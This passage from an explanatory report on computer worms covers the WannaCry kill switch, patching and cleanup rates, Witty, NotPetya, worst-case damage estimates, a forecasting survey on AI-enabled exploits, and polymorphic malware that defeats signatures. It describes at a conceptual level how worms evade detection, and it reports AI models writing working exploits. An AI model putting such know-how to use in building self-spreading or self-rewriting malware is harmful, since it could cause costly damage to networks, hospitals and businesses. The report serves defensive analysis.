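Nobody knows how many machines had lost their files by then. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak, estimated a few hundred thousand. Three weeks later, Neino told Congress that the worm might have affected 1 million to 2 million systems before the switch took effect. Researchers could not get the number from the sinkhole because it recorded nothing from those first hours and many machines shared an internet address.

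The switch also worked only on machines that could reach the website. WannaCry tried to connect directly, so it got no answer on networks that sent all web traffic through a proxy server. Some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the site's domain name. Blocking a domain found in malware is normally sensible, but in this case it let the worm keep running. The SANS Internet Storm Center told administrators not to block the domain, and to set up a substitute website inside their own networks if machines could not reach the real one.

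Disconnecting an organisation from the internet had the same drawback, because copies already inside could no longer reach the website and could keep spreading between its machines.

The authorities sometimes mistook the website for part of the attack. TechCrunch reports that police in France seized two of the researchers' servers because of confusion over whether its domain name was spreading the worm. Two years later, Cloudflare, which by then protected the website, was still receiving a few requests a year to take it down.

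Other people attacked the website deliberately. On Saturday morning, someone used a Mirai botnet to flood it with traffic. More floods followed, and Hackread's *Hackers trying to bring back WannaCry attacks by DDoSing its KillSwitch* cites a peak of 20 gigabits a second. Kryptos Logic kept the website running on rented servers whose capacity could expand to absorb the traffic. Hankins worked about 92 hours in five days. Just after midnight on Tuesday 16 May, the researchers finished moving the website behind protection that Cloudflare provided free.

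A successful attack would not have revived every infection. BGR's *Hackers Are Trying To Bring The WannaCry Ransomware Back From The Dead* notes that WannaCry stopped looking for new victims 24 hours after installing itself. But it resumed searching when a machine restarted, and machines that could not reach the website kept attacking others that could. By December, the switch had stopped about 900 million attempts, including repeated attempts on the same machines, according to Kryptos Logic's year-end review, *WannaCry* (2017).

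Because the switch prevented visible damage, owners had little reason to notice that they were still vulnerable. One organisation had no recorded infections in the first three days, then one on 18 May. A week later, the sinkhole had received almost 150,000 connections from the organisation's network, and Kryptos Logic guessed that at least 15,000 machines were involved. All of them might have lost their files if the website had gone down.

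### New versions of the worm

Hutchins warned on the day after the outbreak that the attackers could remove the check and try again. New versions appeared over the weekend, but the first ones still had a kill switch, which used a different domain name.

Matt Suiche, a security researcher, registered one of the new domain names. Posting as msuiche (2017), he reported that this had stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading the new version. Another supposed version was a false alarm, a file that researchers had uploaded to a malware-checking service. On Monday, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced that the company had registered another domain name, which was receiving about one connection a second.

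Kryptos Logic thought someone with basic skills had edited the original program to insert the new domain names. Removing the check would have been just as easy, so the company suspected that whoever released these versions wanted researchers to find the new switches. These versions spread far less than the original because researchers were now looking for such names and registered them quickly. Many organisations had also patched or disconnected their machines by then.

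Versions without a working switch eventually became common. By 2019, the security company Sophos had found more than 12,000 variants, many of which bypassed the check. They did little harm because their ransomware component was too damaged to encrypt anything. They also protected some machines, since a working copy of WannaCry would skip a machine that already had a broken one. It was also luck that the ransomware component was damaged, because an intact version without the check would have been as destructive as the original.

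### Patches, firewalls and official advice

Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, so their owners had not received the March patch. On the day of the outbreak, Microsoft took the unusual step of releasing an emergency patch for both. Early news reports had suggested that XP was one of the worm's main targets, and about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still used it.

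The emergency patch probably did little to contain WannaCry. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which had had a patch available since March. In Kryptos Logic's laboratory tests, the worm failed to infect Windows XP over the network and sometimes crashed the machine. But XP did have the flaw, so the patch was a sensible precaution against a better-made worm.

According to the National Audit Office, properly managed firewalls between NHS organisations and the internet would have protected even unpatched machines. Like Slammer, WannaCry spread through a known port that few organisations needed to open to the internet.

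On Friday evening, NHS England told trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch or were repairing the damage. The NHS had sent two alerts about the patch before the attack, but had no system for checking whether anyone had acted on them. By Sunday evening, 44% of family doctors' practices had installed the patch. The NHS's technology agency also sent 54 staff to hospitals to help.

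Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the FBI used the sinkhole's records to warn victims. Neino considered this the greatest success of the response, though an incomplete one. He also complained that nobody had clearly told organisations what to do, and that the media had focused on who was responsible.

### Skill and chance

Newspapers called Hutchins an "accidental hero", but his employer, Kryptos Logic, insisted that "this was no accident". The company was right about the registration. Hutchins found the name quickly because he routinely looked for such names, and he already had sinkholes ready to receive the traffic. Friends at other companies sent him the worm and helped him understand it.

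Virus Bulletin argued that someone was bound to register the name, because registering names found in malware was so common. That is probably true, but the timing still mattered. At a doubling time of 1.2 hours, a two-hour delay would have tripled the number of infected machines, leaving aside any that owners patched or disconnected in the meantime. Hutchins registered the name about half an hour after getting home. Skill mattered even more over the following days, when the researchers had to keep the website running under attack.

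The switch itself was luck. WannaCry's developers had chosen a single fixed domain name and left it unregistered, and the worm happened to quit when it got an answer. Hutchins could not have known this when he registered the name. His colleague at first misread the code, but a worm could easily have done what the colleague described.

WannaCry's authors also made little effort to recover. In Kryptos Logic's view, they "all but abandoned the attack", whereas Conficker's author had responded to defenders within weeks by rewriting the worm.

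## Patching campaigns and the machines they never reached

WannaCry's kill switch did not patch or clean machines, so their owners had to. After Blaster, Conficker and WannaCry, most owners patched within weeks or months, and then progress became very slow.

### Patch half-life

The half-life of a flaw is the time owners take to fix half of the affected systems. Gerhard Eschelbeck popularised the measure at Qualys, which scans its customers' networks for known flaws. For critical flaws on internet-facing machines, the half-life fell from 30 days in 2003 to 21 in 2004 and then to 19, according to InformationWeek's *Enterprises Patching Faster Than Ever, But Still Not Fast Enough*. The half-life was 48 days on machines inside company networks, according to Qualys' *The Laws of Vulnerabilities*. Qualys' *Laws 2.0 Declared* (2009) reported an overall half-life of 30 days across all industries,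 ranging from 21 in service companies to 51 in manufacturing.

If the half-life stays constant at h days, the share of machines still unpatched t days after a patch comes out is 2^(−t/h). With a half-life of 30 days, the worms would have found these shares unpatched:

| Worm | Time from patch to outbreak | Machines still unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| Blaster | 26 days | 55% |
| Conficker | 29 days | 51% |
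| WannaCry | 59 days | 26% |
| Slammer | About 6 months | 1.5% |

Patching at this pace is too slow to prevent most outbreaks. If the number of unpatched machines halves every 30 days, reaching the 97.7% protection that could be needed against Code Red takes more than five months.

Patching also slows over time, so the formula underestimates how many machines stay unpatched in later months. It predicts that 10–20% of machines were still unpatched in January 2009, 70 to 100 days after Microsoft released the Conficker patch. Qualys estimated 30% at the time.

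A single half-life doesn't distinguish owners who patch promptly from owners who hardly ever do. Suppose 80% of machines have a half-life of 20 days and the other 20% have a half-life of two years. After three months, 22% of all machines are unpatched, and most of them belong to the slow group. After a year, 14% are still unpatched. The curve drops steeply while the prompt owners patch, then almost flattens.

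Owners are slow to patch for different reasons. Many do not know anything is wrong. Some run pirated copies of Windows and turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy. Owners of unsupported systems may have no patch to install, as happened with Windows XP before WannaCry. Others, like the US Navy before Welchia, wait while they test the patch for faults.

Household devices such as routers and cameras can go for years without anyone maintaining them. In late 2023 someone sent out an update meant to dismantle Mozi, a botnet of such devices. More than two years later, some of the devices were still spreading Mozi.

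### Blaster a year later

Researchers tracked Blaster by monitoring about 16 million internet addresses that no computer was using. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so most of the traffic came from worms and other unwanted probes.

Blaster infections doubled about every nine minutes at first, and a network monitor recorded nearly 15,000 infected addresses an hour at the peak. The count began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, then halved about every 12 hours for four days as owners patched or disconnected machines and networks blocked the worm. At that rate, the count would have dropped below one an hour within a week. But in August 2004, a year after the outbreak, the monitor was still recording up to 500 infected addresses an hour.

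Most of the machines infected with Blaster in 2004 were not part of the original outbreak. Even after the researchers allowed for machines that had changed address within the same block of 256, 73% of the addresses they saw in 2004 matched none from the first outbreak. Blaster had spread to new machines as owners cleaned or switched off the old ones, so cleaning alone could not end it while people kept connecting unpatched computers.

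Microsoft released a Blaster removal tool in January 2004 and said it helped clean 8 million computers that month. Researchers monitoring the worm saw almost no change in their counts of infected addresses, which had never exceeded 106,000 in a day. Their monitor had detected no infection attempts from nearly 95% of the networks on the internet. The tool may have cleaned many machines that the monitor could not detect, such as those behind firewalls, while missing the ones that were still attacking the wider internet.

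Matthew Braverman of Microsoft expected that some computers would never be updated or cleaned. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, he called them "eternal carriers for the worm".

### Conficker after six years

The best study of a long cleanup is *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), which used records from the Conficker sinkholes to compare 62 countries between February 2009 and September 2014. Conficker suited this purpose because its author had abandoned it, so changes in the number of infections after the peak mostly reflected what owners and internet providers did.

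The researchers counted IP addresses by the hour, because weekly counts would have exaggerated infections in countries such as Germany, where home users' IP addresses typically changed every day. They divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers, then fitted a logistic curve to the growth and a constant percentage decline to the period after the peak.

Infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch, when the worm had probably run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country, halving about every 77 weeks. The decline ranged from about 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

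Several countries, including Germany, Australia, Japan and South Korea, had set up national programmes to speed up cleanup. They typically collected data on infected machines and passed it to ISPs, which were supposed to warn their customers. Some also ran websites and call centres to help people remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections grew more slowly, peaked lower or fell faster in countries with these programmes. The difference in rates of decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.54).

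The test compared so few programmes that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Germany's centre also opened in 2010, after much of the country's response to Conficker had happened. But most infected machines were on the networks of consumer ISPs, which the programmes were designed to reach. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent the Conficker data to ISPs, so the ISPs may have failed to act on it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous.

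Ignoring those machines was risky, because whatever had let Conficker in could let in other malware. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker data. The overlap was still 6% when the researchers compared the two lists day by day, which reduced errors from changing addresses.

### WannaCry's remaining machines

About 18 months after the WannaCry outbreak, some 220,000 IP addresses a day and almost 640,000 a week were still contacting the kill-switch website, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage*. The weekly figure probably counts some machines more than once because their addresses changed, as weekly counts of Conficker would have.

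The website's records also missed some infections. Over three months in late 2018, Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts by WannaCry to infect its customers' machines, and all 2,725 variants it analysed from that period could bypass the kill switch.

In *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, Kopriva (2022) used a search engine for connected devices and found that 5,565 publicly reachable machines were still vulnerable in July 2022 to EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used. These machines were not necessarily infected, and the count excludes vulnerable machines inside private networks, where WannaCry had done much of its damage.

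### What raised cleanup rates

Automatic updates have the strongest support. After Blaster, Microsoft relied less on owners to find patches. Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, released in August 2004, turned on the built-in firewall by default and urged users to turn on automatic updates. From 2005, Microsoft sent out a general malware removal tool with its monthly patches.

Braverman reported that 79% of the tool's Blaster removals were on the original version of Windows XP and 21% on Service Pack 1, with almost none on Service Pack 2. This is consistent with the changes having worked, but it does not separate the effect of automatic updates from that of the firewall. People who installed the service pack were also probably more careful to begin with.

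Computers that had received Microsoft's patch automatically were safe from Conficker's original method of entry. Asghari and colleagues found that infections peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in countries with low rates, after allowing for differences in technological development and in how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. They suggested that this was partly because people using pirated software tended to turn off updates, and recommended that manufacturers install security updates by default, even on unlicensed copies. Updates helped much less once a computer was infected, because Conficker turned them off.

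Preparation may have helped as well. According to eWeek's *Sasser*, Microsoft said recovery took 38 days after Blaster but only five after the 2004 Sasser worm. It credited a planned response process and a quick removal tool. The comparison is Microsoft's own, and the two worms differed in other ways.

Replacing old machines eventually removes infections that nobody cleans, if the new machines are not vulnerable. Conficker could not infect Windows 7, for example. But Asghari and colleagues found only a weak link between how fast a country gave up Windows XP and Vista and how fast its Conficker infections declined. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than use of those systems, so people with infected computers replaced them later than average.

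**Notification by ISPs** seems to work when the ISPs commit to it. The two largest Dutch providers ran cleanup programmes before the national one began. Between 2010 and 2013, the share of Dutch Conficker infections on consumer ISP networks fell from 72% to 37%, while in countries without national programmes it fell only from 81% to 75%. Judging by the Dutch figures, infections on ISP networks shrank more than four times as much as those elsewhere in the country, which is hard to explain by national wealth or piracy.

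Finland's infection rates stayed low for years. Its main ISPs, telecoms regulator and national response team had worked together on notification and cleanup since 2005. Two North American ISPs that warned their customers also had low peak infection rates. The ISPs told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were soon infected again.

An ISP can also isolate customers who do not respond to notifications, although those customers may lose internet access. Asghari and colleagues did not measure isolation separately from notification, so the argument for isolation depends more on the growth model than on measured results.

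### Patching and attack times in 2026

Attackers now often exploit a flaw before anyone can patch it. Google's researchers found that the average time from a patch's release to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For 2025, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates an average of −7 days, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch.

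*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a less extreme change. VulnCheck, a security company, identified 495 flaws as newly exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. But the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Google's average and VulnCheck's median can both be right, because a few flaws that attackers use for months before publication can pull an average below zero.

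Patching has not kept up. Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws listed by the US government, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a report by the credit-rating company Moody's that puts the median time to patch at 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 days for others.

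Qualys, which supplied some of Verizon's data, gives a much shorter median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case, whereas Verizon measures the time to fix a flaw fully, which probably explains much of the difference. The nine-day median had not changed, but the number of cases had grown 7.7-fold in four years, to 527 million. Four weeks after a flaw joined the government list, 35% of cases were still open, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9%, or 47 million, had no prospect of being fixed soon.

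Even if only 9% of the machines susceptible to a worm like Code Red stayed unpatched, the outbreak would still grow, because each infected machine would infect about four others in a day instead of 43.

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that defenders find. Microsoft (2026) said in May that its AI tools had found many of the flaws fixed in that month's release, and that it expected larger releases to become normal. In September it released nearly 1,000 fixes, according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026). By then it had issued more fixes in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

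Defenders who find a flaw first gain an advantage only if they can fix it and owners install the fix before attackers find the flaw too. AI can help attackers find it from very little information. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw once he knew "roughly what it was about". He could have exploited it well before the public patch.

So far, there is less evidence that AI has caused a surge in exploitation. Garrity found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. The number exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at about 200 per half-year, even though many more flaws were published. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI was producing "larger haystacks" without more needles. Kutscher attributed most successful intrusions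 in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures, so AI alone cannot be assumed to explain the collapse in exploitation times that year.

CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes bug bounty programmes closing because they received more reports than their staff could check. AI has helped both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, but owners have not sped up their patching to match. Verizon's data end in October 2025 and Moody's in February 2026, so neither would show any faster patching since this year's surge in AI-discovered flaws.

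In June, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off less important ones. Agencies have until 7 December to adopt a three-day deadline for fixing the worst flaws, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). The deadline applies when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, can automate the attack, and can use it to take full control of a device exposed to the internet.

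Three days would be much better than 43, but WannaCry did most of its damage in less than a day. A patch also closes only one way in, and an AI worm could look for others.

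## How much of the containment was luck

Most owners patched too late to stop these worms, but the damage stayed far below what it could have been. This was partly luck, meaning circumstances that helped defenders but that they neither caused nor could count on. One way to identify luck is to ask what would have happened if the worm's author had made one small change.

| Worm | What stopped or limited it | Had defenders prepared this? | A small change by the author |
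|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Patches, a renamed compiler and the lack of any destructive code | No, volunteers improvised | Erasing files on arrival would have ruined machines long before the patches |
| Slammer | Filtering of one port, then restarts and patches | Partly, since routers could already filter | Going quiet after ten minutes would have hidden 75,000 infected machines |
| Blaster | Microsoft gave up the address that the worm was due to flood | No | Naming the real update site would have sent the flood to the source of the patch |
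| Conficker | Blocked domain names, and an author who barely used the botnet | No, the coalition formed after the outbreak | An attack sent over the direct links could have used up to a million machines |
| WannaCry | Registration of one domain name | The sinkholes, yes; the kill switch, no | Leaving out the website check would have let it keep spreading |

Most of these rows involve both skill and luck. Giving up Blaster's target address and blocking Slammer's port were both sensible decisions, but they caused little disruption only because so few legitimate users needed that address or port.

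Defenders had bad luck too. In 1988, for example, the clogged network delayed Andy Sudduth's warning. But every change in the last column would have been easy to make, and two other worms show what happens when defenders get less help.

### Witty

Witty infected computers through a flaw in their firewall software. eEye Digital Security, a research company, found the flaw on 8 March 2004. Ten days later the company announced it jointly with the software's manufacturer, Internet Security Systems, which released corrected versions. The worm appeared the next evening. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, called this the shortest known interval between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of a worm that used it.

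Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses, overwrote a random part of its own disk, and repeated the cycle until it crashed or someone restarted it. The copies varied in size and destination port, so a filter like the one used against Slammer would have missed them. Operators could still filter on the source port, which stayed the same.

Witty also had a large head start. Monitors recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far more than random searching could have found, so the attacker must have had a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled some. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) used the worm's random numbers to trace the machine that had released it, and found that the worm had targeted a US military base first.

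The worm reached most of its roughly 12,000 victims in 45 minutes. It would have needed about 80 minutes if it had started from a single machine, according to the growth equation, which is still too little time to organise a response.

After 12 hours, half of the infected machines had stopped spreading the worm. Shannon and Moore thought this was mainly because the worm had crashed them, though filtering and cleaning also helped. eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* quoted an analysis that predicted Witty would die out and "take all the affected systems with it". In the growth model, the damage shortened D, the time each machine spent spreading the worm, but by then Witty had almost run out of new machines to infect.

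Defenders were lucky in one respect, because a mistake in how Witty chose addresses kept it from ever reaching about 10% of them. Kumar and colleagues inferred that about a tenth of the vulnerable machines escaped. But the count of victims may be too low. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post for the security company F-Secure, argued that many machines corrupted themselves before outside monitors could see them.

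Every victim had made the effort to install security software, and the corrected version had been out for only about a day. Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on users to install patches had "failed spectacularly".

### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, and used the same leaked exploit, EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti attribute it to Russia, which aimed it at Ukraine. It entered companies through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and then spread inside their networks.

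Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue had been available for more than three months when NotPetya spread, but patched machines could still be infected. Smarter MSP explains that NotPetya also used Mimikatz, a tool that collects passwords from a computer's memory. One unpatched machine could therefore give the worm an administrator's password, which let it into patched machines on the same network. The protection threshold of 1 − 1/R assumes that a patched machine is safe, which was not true of these machines.

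NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It had no kill switch that anyone could trigger from outside, and it left staff almost no time to react. "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone," said Craig Williams of Cisco's Talos security team, quoted in InsideHook.

Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine, though it comes from a single anonymous expert. The worm infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70% of those at the post office, where staff tried to shut the systems down once they discovered the attack.

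*NotPetya Malware Attack* (Shields, 2024) lists losses of $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at the delivery company TNT Express, $250 million to $300 million at the shipping company Maersk and $188 million at the food company Mondelēz.

Maersk had backups of almost all its individual servers but none of its 150 or so domain controllers, according to TimeMachineGo's *Sobering Account of the NotPetya Cyberattack* (2018). Domain controllers control who may use which parts of a network. Maersk's controllers copied their data to one another, so each was supposed to be a backup for the rest, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them.

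Only one of Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that manage access to its network, survived the NotPetya attack in 2017. It was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. The office's connection was too slow to send the data to Britain, where Maersk was rebuilding its network, and none of the office's employees had a British visa. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) describes how one of them flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

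The power cut helped Maersk recover but did not contain the worm. NotPetya's design limited its spread, because it used EternalBlue only within networks. Halstead and Righetti think it could have done far more damage if it had also used the exploit between networks, as WannaCry did. That limit was also luck, because Russia chose it, not the defenders.

### What a worse worm might have cost

In *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson imagined a well-funded attacker trying to do as much damage as possible. Their worm would attack widely used Windows services, wipe disks and overwrite the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer. They estimated the direct economic damage at $50 billion or more. Redmond Channel Partner's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004) noted that this figure came from the lower settings of their model.

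Donelan (2004), in *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, gave a range of $52 billion to $103 billion for the damage. He asked how much of that would be an extra cost, since some people already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year.

Halstead and Righetti began with the cost of the 2017 worms. For NotPetya they relied mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which found $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue further down their supply chains. The study leaves out Ukrainian victims but counts sales that may have moved to competitors. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to his country, gives a total of only $2.6 billion.

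NotPetya cost an estimated $10 billion or so. WannaCry cost an estimated $1 billion or so, based on scaling up the losses of English hospitals, with an upper bound of about $4 billion. Four methods were then used to estimate what worst-case versions would have cost.

| Assumption | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry has no kill switch, no patch exists, and it spreads for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Growth never slows and nobody disconnects |
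| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP, as it reportedly cost Ukraine | $408 billion | Depends on one minister's unverified figure |
| The world has to replace 5% of its computers at $500 each | $50 billion | Leaves out lost business |
| Scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's for a ransomware worm that enters companies by email | $85 billion to $193 billion | Lloyd's did not fully explain its calculations |

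For the third method the authors print $25 billion, but their own inputs, 100 million computers at $500 each, give $50 billion.

Halstead and Righetti judged that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion in 2017. They gave little weight to the highest figures, partly because damage does not rise in proportion to infections. A company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest does less additional damage. For an attack today, they use a rough upper limit of $150 billion, since newer versions of Windows and better monitoring make it harder for a worm to spread.

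All these numbers are soft. But even $50 billion would be more than four times what they think WannaCry and NotPetya cost together.

### The GovAI survey

Halstead and Righetti, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also asked how much AI could raise the risk. They focused on what they call elite exploits, which need no action by the victim, give the intruder at least an administrator's control, and work on more than 10 million systems. They think the difficulty of developing such exploits is the main thing keeping less skilled attackers from launching a worm like WannaCry.

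A pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute asked about 2026 under two conditions. In the first, AI improved no further. In the second, AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, to develop an elite exploit within three months, and anyone could download the models without safeguards.

The researchers invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, responded in July and August 2025. In a second round that winter, 13 superforecasters but only four experts responded.

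The median expert put the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage at 41% with the improved AI, about 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster said 15%, a threefold increase. Expected damage from all such worms in the year rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion for experts, and from $10 billion to $33 billion for superforecasters.

Halstead and Righetti found the starting figures implausible, because the record since 2009 suggests damage of around $1 billion a year. They put more weight on a simple model of the first major attack. It divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. If pᵢ is the chance that class i is both able and willing to attack in a given year, then:

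expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage from one attack

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks, assuming the classes act independently. In this model, the improved AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

With so few respondents, one or two people could shift a median noticeably. The researchers recruited whichever experts were easy to reach, and some of them had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents could not discuss their answers. Nobody can score most of the forecasts, because they depend on a hypothetical test result. Respondents generally thought safeguards on closed models, or a four-month head start for defenders, would reduce the risk, but they disagreed about how much.

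The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the elite-exploit threshold in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster expected it around 2030. Then in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws 181 times, whereas an earlier model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now consider those forecasts conservative. Their estimates also leave out worms that change their own code after release.

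### Whether preparation creates luck

Marcus Hutchins triggered WannaCry's kill switch through routine work, which suggests that people who regularly look for weaknesses are more likely to get lucky and find one in time.

NotPetya shows the limit of that argument. When it spread six weeks after WannaCry, researchers had the same skills and sinkholes, plus recent experience, but the worm had no kill-switch domain for them to register.

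A better argument is that worm authors make so many mistakes that defenders can count on finding one, even if they cannot predict which. The Morris worm, Code Red and Witty all contained errors that helped defenders. But few errors help as much as WannaCry's did. Witty's error spared only a small share of its targets, and Slammer's error protected nobody. Halstead and Righetti also expect AI to help worm authors avoid such errors.

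Organisations can sometimes replace luck with preparation at little cost. Maersk relied on a power cut to preserve a copy of its domain controller only because it had not deliberately kept one offline. The few networks that already blocked port 1434 did not have to rely on a mistake by Slammer's author.

### Authors who hold back

If worm authors limit the damage for reasons that will still apply next time, defenders can partly count on their restraint. Halstead and Righetti examined a list of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023, which omits Witty, and classed only four as data-damaging: ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya.

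Criminals who want money have good reason to avoid attention. According to an account that Halstead and Righetti cite, Conficker spread so widely that it became "too hot to use" for the Ukrainian group behind it. Some Working Group members also suspected that publicity had frightened the author off. States have to worry that a worm will hit them or their allies. NotPetya damaged companies in Russia, which has not released a similar worm since.

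This restraint is much less reliable among individuals because there are so many of them. Halstead and Righetti estimate an 85% chance that, in a given year, at least one professional hacker working alone would release a data-damaging worm if able to. For organised groups of about ten experienced hackers, they estimate 4%, though the median expert in their survey said 60% and the median superforecaster said 90%. So far, the people least likely to hold back have also been the least able to build such a worm. AI that could write elite exploits for them would remove that protection.

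## Malware that rewrites itself and the limits of signatures

Every copy of Slammer contained the same 376 bytes, and every copy of the Morris worm looked for the compiler under the same name. Defenders who had studied one copy could therefore recognise or block all the others. Virus writers were already varying their copies by 1990, but few worm authors did the same. Language models make variation easier, and they can vary the attack as well as the code.

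### How signatures work

A signature is a fixed pattern, usually a string of bytes, that defences use to recognise known malware. To write one, an analyst isolates a copy of the malware, finds code that stays the same in every copy, and checks that harmless files and traffic do not contain it. Antivirus programs then search files for the string, and network devices drop packets that contain it.

A signature string has to be long enough not to turn up by chance. In N bytes of random data, a given k-byte pattern appears about N/256ᵏ times. Diomidis Spinellis pointed out in a 2003 paper that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music probably contains any four-byte pattern. For a disk that size, the formula gives about four matches for a four-byte pattern, but only a one-in-a-billion chance of a match for an eight-byte pattern. A few dozen bytes from a worm are therefore a very reliable signature, provided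 ordinary programs do not contain the same bytes.

The drawback of signatures was that they took hours or even days to write, according to *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004). That was far too slow for Slammer.

### Polymorphic and metamorphic malware

A polymorphic virus encrypts its main body with a different key in each copy, so the bytes differ. It has to decrypt itself before it can run, so it also carries a short decryption routine, which it varies from copy to copy. Mark Washburn's 1260, a demonstration virus from 1990, is an early example. The decrypted body is the same in every copy, so antivirus companies run a suspicious program in a controlled simulation until it decrypts itself, and then search for that body.

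A metamorphic virus rewrites all of its code in each copy, so a scanner has no constant body of code to find. It adds, removes, reorders and replaces instructions without changing what the program does. W32/Simile, a Windows virus from 2002, worked this way.

### Why no detector can be perfect

Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can detect every virus without error. He used a contradiction:

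1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly reports whether that program is a virus.
2. A programmer can then write a program, C, that contains a copy of D and starts by running D on C itself.
3. If D reports that C is a virus, C stops without infecting anything. C is then not a virus, so D is wrong.
4. If D reports that C is harmless, C infects other programs. C is then a virus, so D is wrong again.
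5. D gives the wrong answer either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Evans notes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that similar arguments apply to any interesting behaviour, so the impossibility result also covers worms. It holds regardless of the detector's computing power, so better AI cannot get round it.

The proof shows only that every detector fails on some program, not that such programs are common. Evans stresses that a detector can still be right nearly all the time. Designers can also choose which errors to accept. A detector could catch every virus by flagging every program, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none, but antivirus companies accept some missed viruses and some false alarms. Cohen wrote that every virus can be detected by some scheme, though no scheme detects every virus.

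Antivirus programs usually have an easier task than Cohen's, because they look for versions of viruses that analysts already know. But Spinellis proved that when a known virus of limited length changes from copy to copy, it can still be extremely hard to always tell whether a program descends from it.

He built his example around a logical formula, such as "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀". Each generation of the virus tries the next combination of true and false values, and records whether any combination so far has made the formula true. N variables have 2ᴺ combinations, so trying them all for 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ tests. Determining whether a final copy marked "true" is a genuine descendant also determines whether the formula can ever be true. That is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, one of a group of problems that researchers generally expect no method can solve quickly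 in every case.

Spinellis also described an easy workaround, in which a detector flags anything with the virus's general structure, whatever values the virus had recorded. It would sometimes flag a program that could not have descended from the virus, but few users would mind, and the search time would grow only in proportion to the program's length. He was more worried that metamorphic viruses might one day have so little in common that even a "good-enough" detector would miss them or flag many legitimate files.

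### Writing signatures automatically

Analysts could not write signatures quickly enough to stop fast worms, so researchers tried to automate the work. Their first systems looked for the same content being sent between many different machines, because a spreading worm does this and few other programs do.

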